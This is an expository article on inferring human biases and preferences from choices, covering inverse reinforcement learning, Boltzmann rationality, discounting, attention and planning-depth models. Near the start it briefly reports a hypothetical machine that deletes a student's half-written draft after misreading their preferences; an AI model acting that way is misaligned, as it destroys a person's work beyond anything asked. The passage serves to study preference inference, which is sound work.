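# Inferring Human Biases from Behaviour, and Whether They Can Be Removed

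## What is a bias in a model of decision-making?

People's choices depend on what they want and on how well they pursue it. A cognitive bias is a systematic error in that pursuit, one that people make repeatedly in the same direction. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists all try to use people's choices to infer what they want, and in machine learning the main family of methods for this is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Biases make this inference hard because an observer sees only the choice and has to decide how much of it is due to what the person wants and how much is due to error.

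Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month before the deadline and still misses it. The more likely explanation is the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own tasks will take. An observer who took the behaviour at face value would instead conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them, which is implausible. The same behaviour also fits a student who overestimated the time and wanted to finish even later. An observer who blamed a weakness for short-term pleasure might decide that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues point out that a machine that drew this last conclusion might delete the half-written draft so that the student could enjoy writing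 it again.

The error is real and large. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students in the last semester of a thesis course and asked when they would submit. Their best estimates averaged 33.9 days and their actual times averaged 55.5 days, excluding four students who had still not submitted when the records stopped two semesters later. Only 29.7% finished by their own best estimate, and fewer than half finished even by the date they gave when asked to assume that everything would go as poorly as it possibly could. The estimates did carry information, since students who predicted a longer time tended to take longer (a correlation of 0.77). Shah's student is a little unusual in one respect, because Buehler and colleagues note that people typically meet important deadlines but miss their own predictions.

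### The parts of a decision

To locate the student's error, we need to separate the parts of the decision. A *state* is the situation a person is in, and an *action* is something the person can do there. A *reward function* (economists say utility function) assigns each outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it. A *policy* specifies what the person does in every state, or how likely they are to take each action. The *planner* is the process that turns the reward function into the policy.

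Here is the student's problem with some invented numbers. The state is "six weeks before the deadline". The student can start now, or take two weeks off and start a month ahead. Submitting on time is worth 10 points to the student and the two free weeks are worth 2. In truth, starting now gives a 90% chance of submitting on time and waiting gives 40%. The expected rewards are

- start now: 0.9 × 10 = 9
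- wait: 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6

so a planner that maximises expected reward at the true odds produces the policy "start now". The student, who thinks the paper will take two weeks, puts the chances at 100% and 90%. On those beliefs starting now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 2 + 9 = 11, so the student waits. The reward function is the same in both calculations. Only the planner differs.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person's decision-making as a function $p$, the planner, that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $\pi$, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ that yields the observed policy is a *decomposition* of that policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that there are always many such pairs. Shah and colleagues also give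 the planner a description of the environment, which lets them ask whether a person plans the same way across tasks.

A *bias* is a systematic way in which a planner departs from a stated standard of rational choice. The standard must be stated because it determines what counts as a mistake. The student errs by 3 points if the standard is "maximise expected reward at the true odds", but makes no mistake under the weaker standard "do the best you can given what you believe". A *heuristic* is a shortcut for deciding that saves effort, such as imagining the work going to plan and counting the days. It may produce a bias in some situations and work well in others.

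### Working backwards

IRL runs the planner in reverse. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states the problem in one line: infer a reward function $R$ from a policy $\pi$ that someone computed from $R$. Nobody can do this without assuming something about how the computation went. The simplest assumption is that the person always picks the best action, but real people slip now and then, and a single slip would contradict it. Most methods therefore assume *Boltzmann rationality*, on which better actions are more likely and no action is impossible:

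$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the sum runs over all the actions open to them. The number $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person comes closer to never making a mistake. With two options the formula depends only on the gap between them:

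$$P(\text{start now}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(9-6)}}$$

For a student who knows the true odds, this gives:

| $\beta$ | Starts now | Waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 18% |
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

A wider gap would push the percentages further apart at the same $\beta$. So on this assumption people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, which is a fair first guess about human behaviour.

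The formula is still in everyday use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-option version of the formula as the standard way to infer a reward function from those judgements. Developers typically fix $\beta$ at one value for everybody, which, as Horter and colleagues observe, treats every departure from the reward function as uniform random noise.

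### Noise and systematic error

Noise does not mislead the observer in the long run. Suppose an observer knows the true odds, that $\beta = 1$ and that submitting on time is worth 10, but does not know the value $L$ that the student places on the two free weeks. Starting now is worth 9 and waiting is worth $L + 4$, so the formula makes the log-odds of waiting equal to $L - 5$. A student who has the odds right but slips at random will wait for about 5% of papers, which is log-odds of −3. The observer can infer the gap in value between the two options from how often the student slips, so they solve $L - 5 = -3$ and get the right answer, $L = 2$.

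The overconfident student has the same wants and makes equally noisy choices, but compares 11 with 10 and so waits for 73% of papers, which is log-odds of +1. The observer solves $L - 5 = 1$ and gets $L = 6$, three times the true value. More papers will only make the observer surer of 6. An assistant that planned with this reward function would value waiting at 10 and starting now at 9, so it would advise the student to wait. Given what the student actually wants, waiting is worth 6 and starting now 9.

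If the observer holds $L$ at 2, no positive $\beta$ makes the worse option the more common choice. The best the observer can do is set $\beta$ to 0 and conclude that the student is choosing between the two options at random, in which case the choices carry no information about what the student wants.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, distinguish noise, which is independent from one choice to the next, from systematic errors, which are consistent over time. In their example, a person walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is better. A Boltzmann model with a known reward function still predicts route B on the fifth day with high confidence, because in the model earlier choices have no bearing on later ones. Systematic errors therefore make the predictions wrong if the reward function is fixed, and distort the reward function if it is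 inferred from the behaviour.

Shah made the same point in an interview with Daniel Filan. A Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, like coin flips, so someone who makes the same mistake every time would have to get tails whenever they reach that situation. That is very unlikely, so the model infers that the person wanted the bad action. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

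The Boltzmann model still has the advantage of assuming little about people. Filan suggested that this may be sensible if people are biased in so many strange ways. Shah mostly agreed: a model of human choice has to give every action a decent probability and better actions a higher one, and the Boltzmann formula does both with little else built in. Shah expected it to need more data than a model with the right biases, and probably to settle on the wrong reward function wherever people err systematically. How much that matters depends on the task. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks simple error models are good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one point to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. In Christiano's view "humans are not rational agents with some noise on top". A perfectly accurate copy of a person would copy their mistakes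 too. The model of those mistakes is the most important part of IRL, because it is the only part that lets a machine identify which human behaviour to leave out.

### Three things "what the person wants" can mean

So far we have known the student's reward function because we invented the numbers. For a real person, we could infer it from at least three kinds of preferences. *Revealed preferences* are those an observer infers from the person's actions, assuming the person is fully rational. *Stated preferences* are those the person reports, assuming the report is accurate. *Idealised preferences* are those the person would have under better conditions, such as complete information, unlimited capacity to think and no lapses of self-control.

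Revealed, stated and idealised preferences can easily differ. The smoker's behaviour reveals a preference for cigarettes, but the smoker says they would prefer to quit. The student's behaviour reveals a preference for starting late, though the student might sincerely say that finishing on time matters far more than two weeks off. The student's idealised preference is to start now, because that is what they would do if they knew the true odds.

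Defining a bias as whatever keeps behaviour away from idealised preferences is circular, because people usually define idealised preferences as what is left once the biases are gone. Describing a bias by the part of the decision it alters avoids this circularity.

### What kind of thing is a bias?

Biases are several different kinds of object. Mathematically, one can always represent them as part of the planner, but that hides what they have in common with each other and, more awkwardly, what some of them have in common with preferences.

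Some biases are changed beliefs. *Overconfidence* belongs here. In the simulations of Shah and colleagues, an overconfident agent takes the most likely result of a move to be even likelier than it is, and so walks the short path beside a large penalty area, underestimating the risk of slipping in. The student's two-week estimate is a bias of this kind. (Not every false belief is a bias. A person who walks to a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed is only ignorant, unless the ignorance follows a pattern.)

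Other biases limit what a person considers when planning. A person with *limited foresight*, or myopia, looks only a few steps ahead and takes the best reward within that range, without considering a larger one further off. A person with *limited attention* leaves out parts of the situation before planning starts. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulate a driver who ignores ice on the road and then plans correctly for a road without ice.

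That driver's behaviour also shows that a reward function cannot always account for a bias. Banerjee and colleagues gave a standard IRL method the driver's true reward function and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the noise and the discount on future reward. The best-fitting policy was still much noisier than the driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also largely avoided the second of two ice patches, though the driver had visited both about equally often.

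*Time inconsistency* is a bias that changes the weight on part of the reward. In one common model, hyperbolic discounting, a reward $d$ days away counts for $1/(1+d)$ of its full value. A person who discounts this way prefers 110 dollars in 31 days (worth 3.44 today) to 100 dollars in 30 days (worth 3.23). On day 30, the 100 dollars is worth its full 100 and the 110 dollars due the next day is worth only 55, so the person switches. Exponential discounting, which takes off the same fraction for each day of delay, never produces this reversal.

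Boltzmann noise would be a separate item on this list, as a change to the final step, where the person picks an action after weighing all the options.

Biases are hard to distinguish from preferences when they have the same form. Someone may recoil from a certain sort of job applicant, disapprove of this reaction and want to be rid of it. The prejudice ranks applicants just as a preference would, and only the person's disapproval marks it as an error. Even preferences that people endorse can act as biases. Most people have conflicting preferences, so anyone who reduces them to a single reward function has to leave some out, and the omitted preferences still pull behaviour away from that function.

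A model can represent *anchoring*, the pull of a number or idea that a person met early on, as a change in either beliefs or preferences. Horter and colleagues describe a physician who starts from a diagnosis of asthma and gives too little weight to later signs of heart failure. This is a dangerous change in belief. But when a number that someone has just seen moves the price they will pay for a bottle of wine, they could be misjudging what the wine is worth to them, or they could simply prefer to pay something near that number. An observer will want to correct the price only if they take the first reading.

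## If we know what a person wants, how can their biases be read from their choices?

The earlier observer knew the overconfident student's true odds but not how much the student valued two free weeks, and inferred a value three times too high. An observer who knows the rewards can use the same choices to infer the student's beliefs. Suppose the rewards are still 10 points for submitting on time and 2 for the free weeks, and $\beta = 1$. Let $g$ be how much the student thinks starting now adds to the chance of submitting on time. Waiting is then worth $2 - 10g$ more than starting now, and at $\beta = 1$ that difference is the log-odds of waiting. The student waits for 73% of papers, so the log-odds are +1 and $g = 0.1$. The student therefore acts as if starting now adds 10 percentage points to the chance of submitting on time, when it really adds 50.

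Even so, we can infer only the gap between the student's two beliefs, because only the gap affects the choices. A student who believes the chances are 100% for starting now and 90% for waiting makes the same choices as one who believes they are 60% and 50%. The true chances are 90% and 40%, so the first student is overconfident about both plans, while the second is too pessimistic about starting now and slightly too optimistic about waiting.

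Most research infers people's preferences from sequences of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the economic and machine-learning methods for doing this, and both usually start by assuming that people choose rationally. To infer a bias, the observer needs a setting where the reward is clear. In chess, for example, Rawat and Rust give the reward as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The reward is almost as clear in experiments with money. An investigator can also stipulate what a person ought to be aiming at and measure how far their behaviour falls short of it.

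### The recipe

First, write down a planner with the reward function $R$ filled in and the bias left as one or more unknown numbers, $\theta$. For each candidate $\theta$, calculate how probable the planner makes each choice that the person actually made. Then search for the $\theta$ that makes the whole record most probable:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_t \log P(a_t \mid s_t; R, \theta)$$

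Here $a_t$ is the action the person took in state $s_t$. This method is called *maximum-likelihood estimation*. The probability of a long record is a product of many numbers below 1, which a computer may round down to zero. Summing logarithms avoids this problem.

If a planner waits with probability $P$, the probability that it waits for a given 73 papers out of 100, as the student did, is $P^{73}(1-P)^{27}$. This is highest at $P = 0.73$, which corresponds to $g = 0.1$. A student with accurate beliefs ($g = 0.5$) would wait 5% of the time. The student's record is about $10^{72}$ times more probable at $g = 0.1$ than at $g = 0.5$, so if the assumed rewards and noise are right, the observer can be very sure that the student is biased.

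The search gets harder with more parameters. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, warn that a search can stop at a value of $\theta$ that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, and advise starting it from many different points. They also advise a test called *parameter recovery*, which means simulating choices with known parameters, fitting the model to those choices and checking whether the fit recovers the known values. In their example, simulated players choose 1,000 times between two slot machines that pay out 20% and 80% of the time. The fit recovers $\beta$ well between 1 and 10 but less well outside that range. Very large values are hard to recover because they all produce almost the same behaviour.

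Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a best-case scenario because the researcher fits the same model that generated the choices. Human minds are probably more complicated than any such model.

### $100 now or $110 tomorrow

Hyperbolic discounting is a convenient example because the simplest version has one bias parameter. An amount $A$ after a delay of $D$ days has the value

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

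where a larger $k$ means more impatience. (The $1/(1+d)$ rule is the case $k = 1$.) Assume that utility is linear in money, so that $110 is worth exactly 1.1 times as much as $100 on the same day. Someone takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. What is their $k$?

The first choice requires

$$100 > \frac{110}{1+k}, \quad \text{so} \quad k > 0.1 \text{ per day.}$$

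The second requires

$$\frac{110}{1+31k} > \frac{100}{1+30k}, \quad \text{so} \quad 10 + 200k > 0,$$

which is true for every $k$ from zero upwards. The second choice therefore does nothing to narrow down $k$. Its use is in ruling out exponential discounting, which multiplies value by a constant $\delta$ for each day of delay. Taking $100 now means that $100 > 110\delta$, so $\delta$ is below 0.909. Waiting the extra day a month from now means that $110\delta^{31} > 100\delta^{30}$, so $\delta$ is above 0.909. No constant rate satisfies both.

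The two choices give a lower bound on $k$ but no upper bound. For a choice between $100 in $d$ days and $110 in $d+1$ days, the formula predicts that the person will wait for the larger sum whenever $k(10-d) < 1$. When $d$ is 10 or more, it predicts that everyone will wait, however impatient they are, so the observer has to ask about next week rather than next month to get an upper bound. If the person prefers $110 in 6 days to $100 in 5, then $k$ is below 0.2, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.2.

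Researchers also study how to choose good questions. *TestBED* (2026), a toolkit for designing experiments, includes a version of this task in which each question offers some amount today or 100 after a delay, and the designer picks both the amount and the delay. Each answer shows whether $k$ is above or below a threshold. For $50 today against $100 in five days, the threshold is 0.2.

Real people also slip, so researchers put the discounted values through the Boltzmann formula. *Centaur* (2024), which presents a general model of human cognition, uses this likelihood for choices between sooner and later rewards, with $k$ and $\beta$ as its two free parameters. At $\beta = 0.1$ per dollar, the probability of our person making both original choices is:

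| $k$ per day | Probability of both choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.197 |
| 0.1 | 0.273 |
| 0.2 | 0.366 |
| 0.5 | 0.477 |
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.502 |
| 10 | 0.500 |

The curve peaks at about $k = 1.8$, but $k = 10$ explains the choices almost equally well, so it would be a mistake to report 1.8 as the person's discount rate.

Noise also makes the exponential model possible again, because one of the two choices could be a mistake. But whatever $\delta$ is, the model gives at least one of the choices a probability of a half or less, so it gives the pair a probability of at most a half. If the person makes the same two choices ten times each, the model gives the full record a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. A hyperbolic discounter with $k = 0.2$ and $\beta = 5$ would produce the same record 93% of the time.

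The hyperbolic formula can outperform exponential discounting without being correct. Cheung (2024) notes that any non-exponential discounting may produce inconsistent choices over time. Behavioural economists mostly use a *quasi-hyperbolic* model, which combines ordinary exponential discounting with a single extra markdown on everything that is not immediate. With a markdown factor of 0.9 and a daily discount factor of $\delta = 0.99$, $110 tomorrow is worth $98 today, so the person takes $100 today instead. If both payments are a month further away, the markdown applies to both and cancels, so the person waits for the $110. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) gives a maximum-likelihood estimator for both factors from sequences of choices. It uses the same principle of multiplying together the probabilities of everything each person did and of the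 changes in their circumstances.

The inferred range of $k$ also depends on the utility function. If the person values money by its square root, $110 is worth only 1.049 times as much as $100, and the first choice implies only that $k$ is above 0.049. An observer who does not know the utility function has to infer it along with $k$.

*In search of the preference reversal zone* tested how well fitted discount rates predict what people do next. It fitted models to the choices of 107 participants, then predicted which pairs of choices should show a reversal for each person. It found little evidence that either hyperbolic or exponential models could predict when the reversals would happen. The hyperbolic models predicted somewhat better, but the exponential ones generally fitted the original choices better. So $k$ may summarise a person's past choices fairly well and still be a poor guide to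 when their preferences will reverse.

### How far ahead does a player look?

Games are useful for studying biases that limit what a person considers, because they have a clear goal and leave plenty of room for error. Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, studied people with damage to a region low in the front of the brain. Such patients often have trouble planning in everyday life, but it was unclear which part of planning goes wrong. Ten of these patients, eight patients with damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people each played 40 games against a computer, trying to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board.

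The model of the player has two main parts. One scores a board by counting useful patterns, such as three in a row with the fourth square empty, and giving each kind a weight. The other searches ahead through possible moves, following the most promising first and discarding those that score too far below the best. Two further parameters allow for error by setting the chance that the player overlooks any given pattern and the chance that they move at random. For each player, Holton and colleagues searched for the ten parameter values that made that player's moves most probable. They then reduced these to three measures: how deep the player searches, how good their weights are and how often they miss a pattern. Earlier work had found these measures to be more stable than the parameters when the same person plays again.

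The patients with damage to the region being studied played worse than both other groups. According to the fitted model, they searched less deeply and overlooked more. A win-loss record could not have distinguished these two problems, because a player can lose either by missing a threat already on the board or by not looking far enough ahead to see one coming. The sizes of the differences between groups are uncertain, however, because there were only ten patients.

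*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that a person's fitted search depth is a fixed trait. Participants had 60 seconds to trace a path on a phone screen through every gem on a grid without crossing the same point twice. In the easiest problems, going to the nearest gem each time was enough. In others, this led to a dead end, and the player had to plan up to eight gems ahead. For each problem, Eluchans and colleagues ran eight planners that differed only in depth, 500 times each, and compared the planners' results with the number of gems each person collected before first turning back.

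The depth that best explained people's first attempts was generally the minimum that the problem required. People looked one gem ahead when one was enough and further when they had to. An observer who had watched only the easy problems would have concluded that these people were badly short-sighted, and would then have predicted failure on the hard ones. (The analysis covered the 65 people, out of 160 recruits, who tried at least 80 of the 90 problems, so it may describe unusually persistent players.)

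### What a driver overlooks

In the board game, players miss patterns at random. Attention can also favour some kinds of object over others. An observer never sees what a person has in mind, so Banerjee and colleagues infer such biases from behaviour, using a method they call *attention-aware inverse planning*. Their simulated driver, who ignored ice, first chooses which objects to represent and then plans a route as if nothing else existed.

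Take a driver who wants to overtake. There is a slow car ahead, another car in the passing lane and a parked car at the side of the road. A driver who leaves out the car in the passing lane may crash into it. Including the parked car changes nothing about the best plan and is one more thing to keep in mind. The sensible choice is to represent the two moving cars and forget the third. Banerjee and colleagues call a set of represented objects $C$ a *construal*, and define its value of representation as

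$$\text{VOR}(s, C) = V(s, \pi_C) - |C|$$

Here $\pi_C$ is the policy that would be best if only the objects in $C$ were present, $V(s, \pi_C)$ is the reward this policy earns in the real situation, where all objects are present, and $|C|$ is the number of objects in $C$. Each object in $C$ requires one point of mental effort.

The bias comes in as a second term. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice by habit, and someone from southern California may have the habit of ignoring it. Each type of object $i$ gets a weight $\lambda_i$, positive for a tendency to notice it and negative for a tendency to overlook it. With $n_i(C)$ as the number of visible objects of that type in the construal, the probability of forming construal $C$ is

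$$P(C \mid s, \lambda) \propto \exp\Big(\text{VOR}(s, C) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, n_i(C)\Big)$$

The driver picks one construal at the start and keeps it for the whole trip. Because the observer cannot see which one, the likelihood of a trip has to cover all of them:

$$P(\text{trip} \mid \lambda) = \sum_C P(C \mid s_1, \lambda) \prod_t \pi_C(a_t \mid s_t)$$

For each construal the driver might have had in mind, the observer multiplies how likely that construal was by how well it explains the driving, then adds up the results. The best estimate of the bias is the set of weights that makes this sum largest.

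Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated drivers in a small grid world. A driver earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and lost 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ended the trip. Ice had no direct penalty, but it made the car slip sideways with probability 0.4. Each driver had its own weights for ice, cones and parked cars, drawn at random between −50 and 50, and made 125 trips across 25 layouts. The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but for parked cars, the most dangerous objects to ignore, it did much worse.

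When the stakes are high, the value of representation outweighs the bias. Suppose that leaving a certain parked car out of the construal would lower the driver's score by 60 points on average. The log-odds of including it are then $60 - 1 + \lambda$. Even at $\lambda = -50$ this comes to 9, so the driver includes the car more than 99.9% of the time. A driver with a strong habit of ignoring parked cars therefore drives the same way as one with a strong habit of noticing them, and an observer cannot tell them apart. Now suppose that leaving out a cone would lower the score by only 5 points. The driver then includes the cone 98% of the time at $\lambda = 0$ and almost never at $\lambda = -10$, so the bias visibly affects behaviour.

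In this model, people override dangerous biases, which makes those biases hard to detect. This result follows from the assumption that the driver selects a construal using the real consequences of each omission. Someone who has never learned that black ice is dangerous does not know those consequences, and could have a dangerous bias that is easy to see in their driving.

Standard IRL could not reproduce the ice-ignoring driver's behaviour, even with a bonus for driving on ice, because its planner always accounts for ice being slippery. A bonus can make the planner seek out ice, but it still plans for slipping, whereas a driver who fails to notice the ice does not. Banerjee and colleagues chose the layout to show that a reward function can fail in this way, so the result does not indicate how often such failures happen. Their attention model fitted the trips best, which is unsurprising because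 it had generated them.

For the last experiment, the researchers chose ten scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. In each scene, one car interacts closely with others, for example by merging onto a highway. The biases now concerned how far another vehicle was from straight ahead, how much its direction differed from the driver's own and whether it was getting closer. To keep the calculation manageable, each construal contained just one other vehicle. The method reliably recovered the weights of 215 simulated drivers from 80 nine-second trips each, or about 12 minutes of driving per driver. The estimates needed roughly that much data to settle.

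The scenes were real and the other cars followed their recorded paths, but the behaviour under study was synthetic. Because the dataset does not record drivers' actions, a trained driving program controlled the car being studied, with most of the traffic hidden from the program. All of these tests are therefore parameter recovery in Wilson and Collins's sense. They establish that the method works if people attend to things the way the model assumes, the reward function is known, the possible biases are listed in advance and attention does not change along the way. The method has not yet been tested as a measure of human drivers' attention.

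### Inverse decision modelling

Discount rates, search depths and attention weights are all parameters of a planner, and one framework can cover them all. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) divides a planner's parameters into two groups. The investigator fixes the *normative* parameters, as a statement of how the person ought to decide, and infers the *descriptive* ones. Ordinary IRL puts the reward function in the descriptive group and assumes away the biases. If the investigator instead fixes the reward function and infers the biases, the question becomes how a person who should be pursuing a given goal falls short of it.

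The fit then finds the behaviour closest to the person's among all those the planner could produce. Jarrett and colleagues claim only that the clinician acts as if the fitted parameters governed their choices, not that the parameters describe what goes on in the clinician's head.

The main example has three descriptive parameters. *Flexibility* is how readily a person departs from default actions to get a better result, *optimism* is how far their view of the world differs from a neutral one, and *adaptivity* is how freely they revise their beliefs in response to evidence. Each has a neutral setting, so a modeller could later reset a fitted parameter to neutral and see what changes.

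In a simulated clinic, half the patients have a disease, and a test for it is right 70% of the time. The clinician can keep testing, losing 1 point per test, or stop and give a diagnosis, which gains 10 points if correct and loses 36 if wrong. Two positive results in a row make the disease 84% likely, and three make it 93% likely. A clinician without biases waits for three before diagnosing the disease.

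Jarrett and colleagues simulated two biased clinicians who both tend to stop after two tests. The optimistic one overestimates how accurate the tests are. For example, someone who takes a 70% accurate test for an 80% accurate one will think the disease 94% likely after two positive results. The unadaptive one judges the tests correctly but settles for less evidence. They need different remedies, because learning how unreliable the test is would help only the optimistic clinician.

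Standard IRL cannot tell the optimistic clinician from the unadaptive one. The true penalty for a wrong diagnosis is 3.6 times the reward for a correct one. Under the assumption that both clinicians were rational, IRL gave a ratio of 2.7 for the optimistic clinician and 2.6 for the unadaptive one, each with a margin of about 0.3. An observer would conclude from these estimates that both care less about misdiagnosis than they should. When the reward function was fixed and the biases were free to vary, a fit to 1,000 simulated cases separated the two clinicians. The fit produced a probability distribution over the parameters rather than a single best value, so it also shows how precisely the data determine them.

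Jarrett and colleagues also applied the framework to real decisions, examining when clinicians ordered an MRI scan in a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. After removing incomplete records, they had 1,626 patients. They set a penalty of 1 point for each scan and a reward of 2.5 for becoming more than 90% certain of a patient's condition. On their scale for optimism, where a higher number is closer to neutral, clinicians scored 3.86 across all patients, 602 for patients with a genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75. The gap between the first score and the other three is large, but the differences among those three mean little because the model uses the inverse of the score, which is below 0.002 for all of them.

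A poor model can still produce neat parameters, so Jarrett and colleagues checked how well theirs predicted decisions it had not been fitted to. It did about as well as neural networks and other methods whose parameters can't be interpreted this way. That makes it a fair description of when clinicians order scans, but does not show that the fitted optimism is a bias. Jarrett and colleagues observe that the pattern agrees with medical knowledge about who is at risk of dementia, so the clinicians may have been responding sensibly to differences between patients. The stipulated reward function gives the same 2.5 points for certainty about every patient. If certainty is worth more for some patients than for others, and clinicians order scans accordingly, the model can only represent that difference as a difference in bias.

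## How can biases and preferences be inferred together?

Jarrett and colleagues had to specify the clinicians' reward function before they could infer any bias. The alternative is to infer the reward function and the bias from the same choices. The observer still decides in advance what kind of bias to look for, such as overconfidence or hyperbolic discounting, but infers how strong it is.

In the student example, suppose the observer knows neither $L$, the value of the two free weeks, nor $g$, the student's belief about how much starting now helps. The log-odds of waiting are $L - 10g$, and the student's record puts them at +1, so $L = 1 + 10g$. This equation fits both earlier answers, an overconfident student with $g = 0.1$ and $L = 2$ and a realistic one with $g = 0.5$ and $L = 6$. Since both predict the same log-odds, observing the student on more papers of the same kind will never show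 which is right.

A different kind of paper might help. Suppose one course counts double, so submitting on time is worth 20 points and the log-odds of waiting are $L - 20g$. These log-odds are 0 for the overconfident student, who waits half the time, and −4 for the realistic student, who waits less than 2% of the time. An observer who sees both kinds of paper has two equations in two unknowns and can solve them.

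This works only if the student has the same beliefs and tastes in both courses. A student who thinks harder about the odds when more is at stake has a different $g$ in each course, so the observer's solution will not match the student in either one.

### The posterior

Real choices seldom give such clean equations, so the standard approach is Bayesian. The observer gives every combination of a reward function $R$ and bias parameters $\theta$ a *prior* probability, then multiplies it by how probable that combination makes the choices:

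$$P(R, \theta \mid a_{1:T}) \propto P(R, \theta) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t; R, \theta)$$

The result is the *posterior*, the probability of each combination of reward function and bias $\theta$ given the observed choices. To find the probability of a reward function regardless of the bias, the observer sums its posterior over all values of $\theta$.

If the student writes only 10-point papers, the posterior is a ridge along the line $L = 1 + 10g$. If the prior is uniform over $g$ between 0 and 0.5 and flat over $L$, then all values of $L$ from 1 to 6 are about equally likely. Observing more papers makes the ridge thinner but no shorter. An observer who expects overconfidence, perhaps because of the psychology students who missed their own predictions, will favour the end of the ridge where $L$ is low. Two observers with different priors could watch the same student for years and still disagree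 about what the free weeks are worth.

### A donut on the way to the café

The founding work is that of Evans and colleagues, who inferred preferences, false beliefs and time inconsistency together. Their planner discounts hyperbolically and also plans ahead:

$$EU_d(s,a) = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $U$ is the reward function, $d$ is the delay counted from the moment of planning, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the person expects to take there. A *naive* discounter expects to weigh rewards later just as they do now, so they predict $a'$ with the delay continuing from $d+1$. A *sophisticated* discounter knows that a reward will count for more once it is close and plans around that, so they predict $a'$ with the delay reset to 0.

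The setting is a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café but goes into a donut shop on the way. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids that branch. A rational person would not take Alice's path. If she wanted a donut, the other branch was closer, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking.

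An example with invented numbers shows how discounting explains both paths. The nearest donut shop is 3 steps from the start. The short route to the café goes in a different direction, passes the other branch after 4 steps, and reaches the café after 6. The detour to the café takes 8 steps. A donut is worth 10 points, the café is worth 25, and $k = 1$ per step.

At the start, the nearest donut is worth 10/4 = 2.5 and the café 25/7 = 3.6, so naive Alice sets off for the café. At the door of the second branch, a donut is worth its full 10 and the café only 25/3 = 8.3, so she goes in. Sophisticated Beth foresees that she would do the same, so to her the short route is worth only a donut in 4 steps, or 10/5 = 2. The detour is worth 25/9 = 2.8, more than either donut, so she takes it.

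An observer has to work in the other direction. If a donut is worth 10 points and neither woman makes random slips, these are the values of the café that fit each path:

| $k$ per step | Alice, if naive | Beth, if sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no value fits | no value fits |
| 0.25 | 14.3 to 15 | no value fits |
| 0.5 | 16 to 20 | no value fits |
| 1 | 17.5 to 30 | 22.5 to 30 |
| 2 | 18.6 to 50 | 24.3 to 50 |

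The bias and the preference constrain each other. Alice must value the café enough to set out for it, but not so much that she could resist the donut. If the café's value were above Beth's range, she would trust herself to walk past the donut shop and would have no reason for the detour. Evans and colleagues found the same pattern in their posterior for Beth, whose choices were most probable when the café's value and the discount rate were in balance.

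Their model also treated the type of discounter, the amount of noise and the person's beliefs as unknown. They gave each unknown a flat prior over a limited range and calculated the posterior on a grid of values. From Alice's path, they inferred that she was either naive or very noisy. Beth's detour passes the noodle shop, so another possible explanation for her path is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. If she was confident that it was open, the best explanation is that she likes noodles a lot, but if she thought it was closed, her path reveals nothing about whether she likes them.

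In a longer example, the same person ate donuts on two of three trips and took the detour to the café on the third. The model put the probability that this person preferred the café at 0.59, and this rose when the prior allowed for less noise. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the detour only as a mistake.

### Would people agree?

Alice and Beth are fictional, so they have no real preferences to check the model's inferences against. Evans and colleagues instead compared those inferences with people's judgments, assuming that people are good at reading each other's preferences in simple everyday settings.

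In one experiment, 120 people were told that the person on the map knew all about the restaurants, and saw two earlier trips that suggested the person liked the café. They then rated four explanations of either Alice's or Beth's path. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth.

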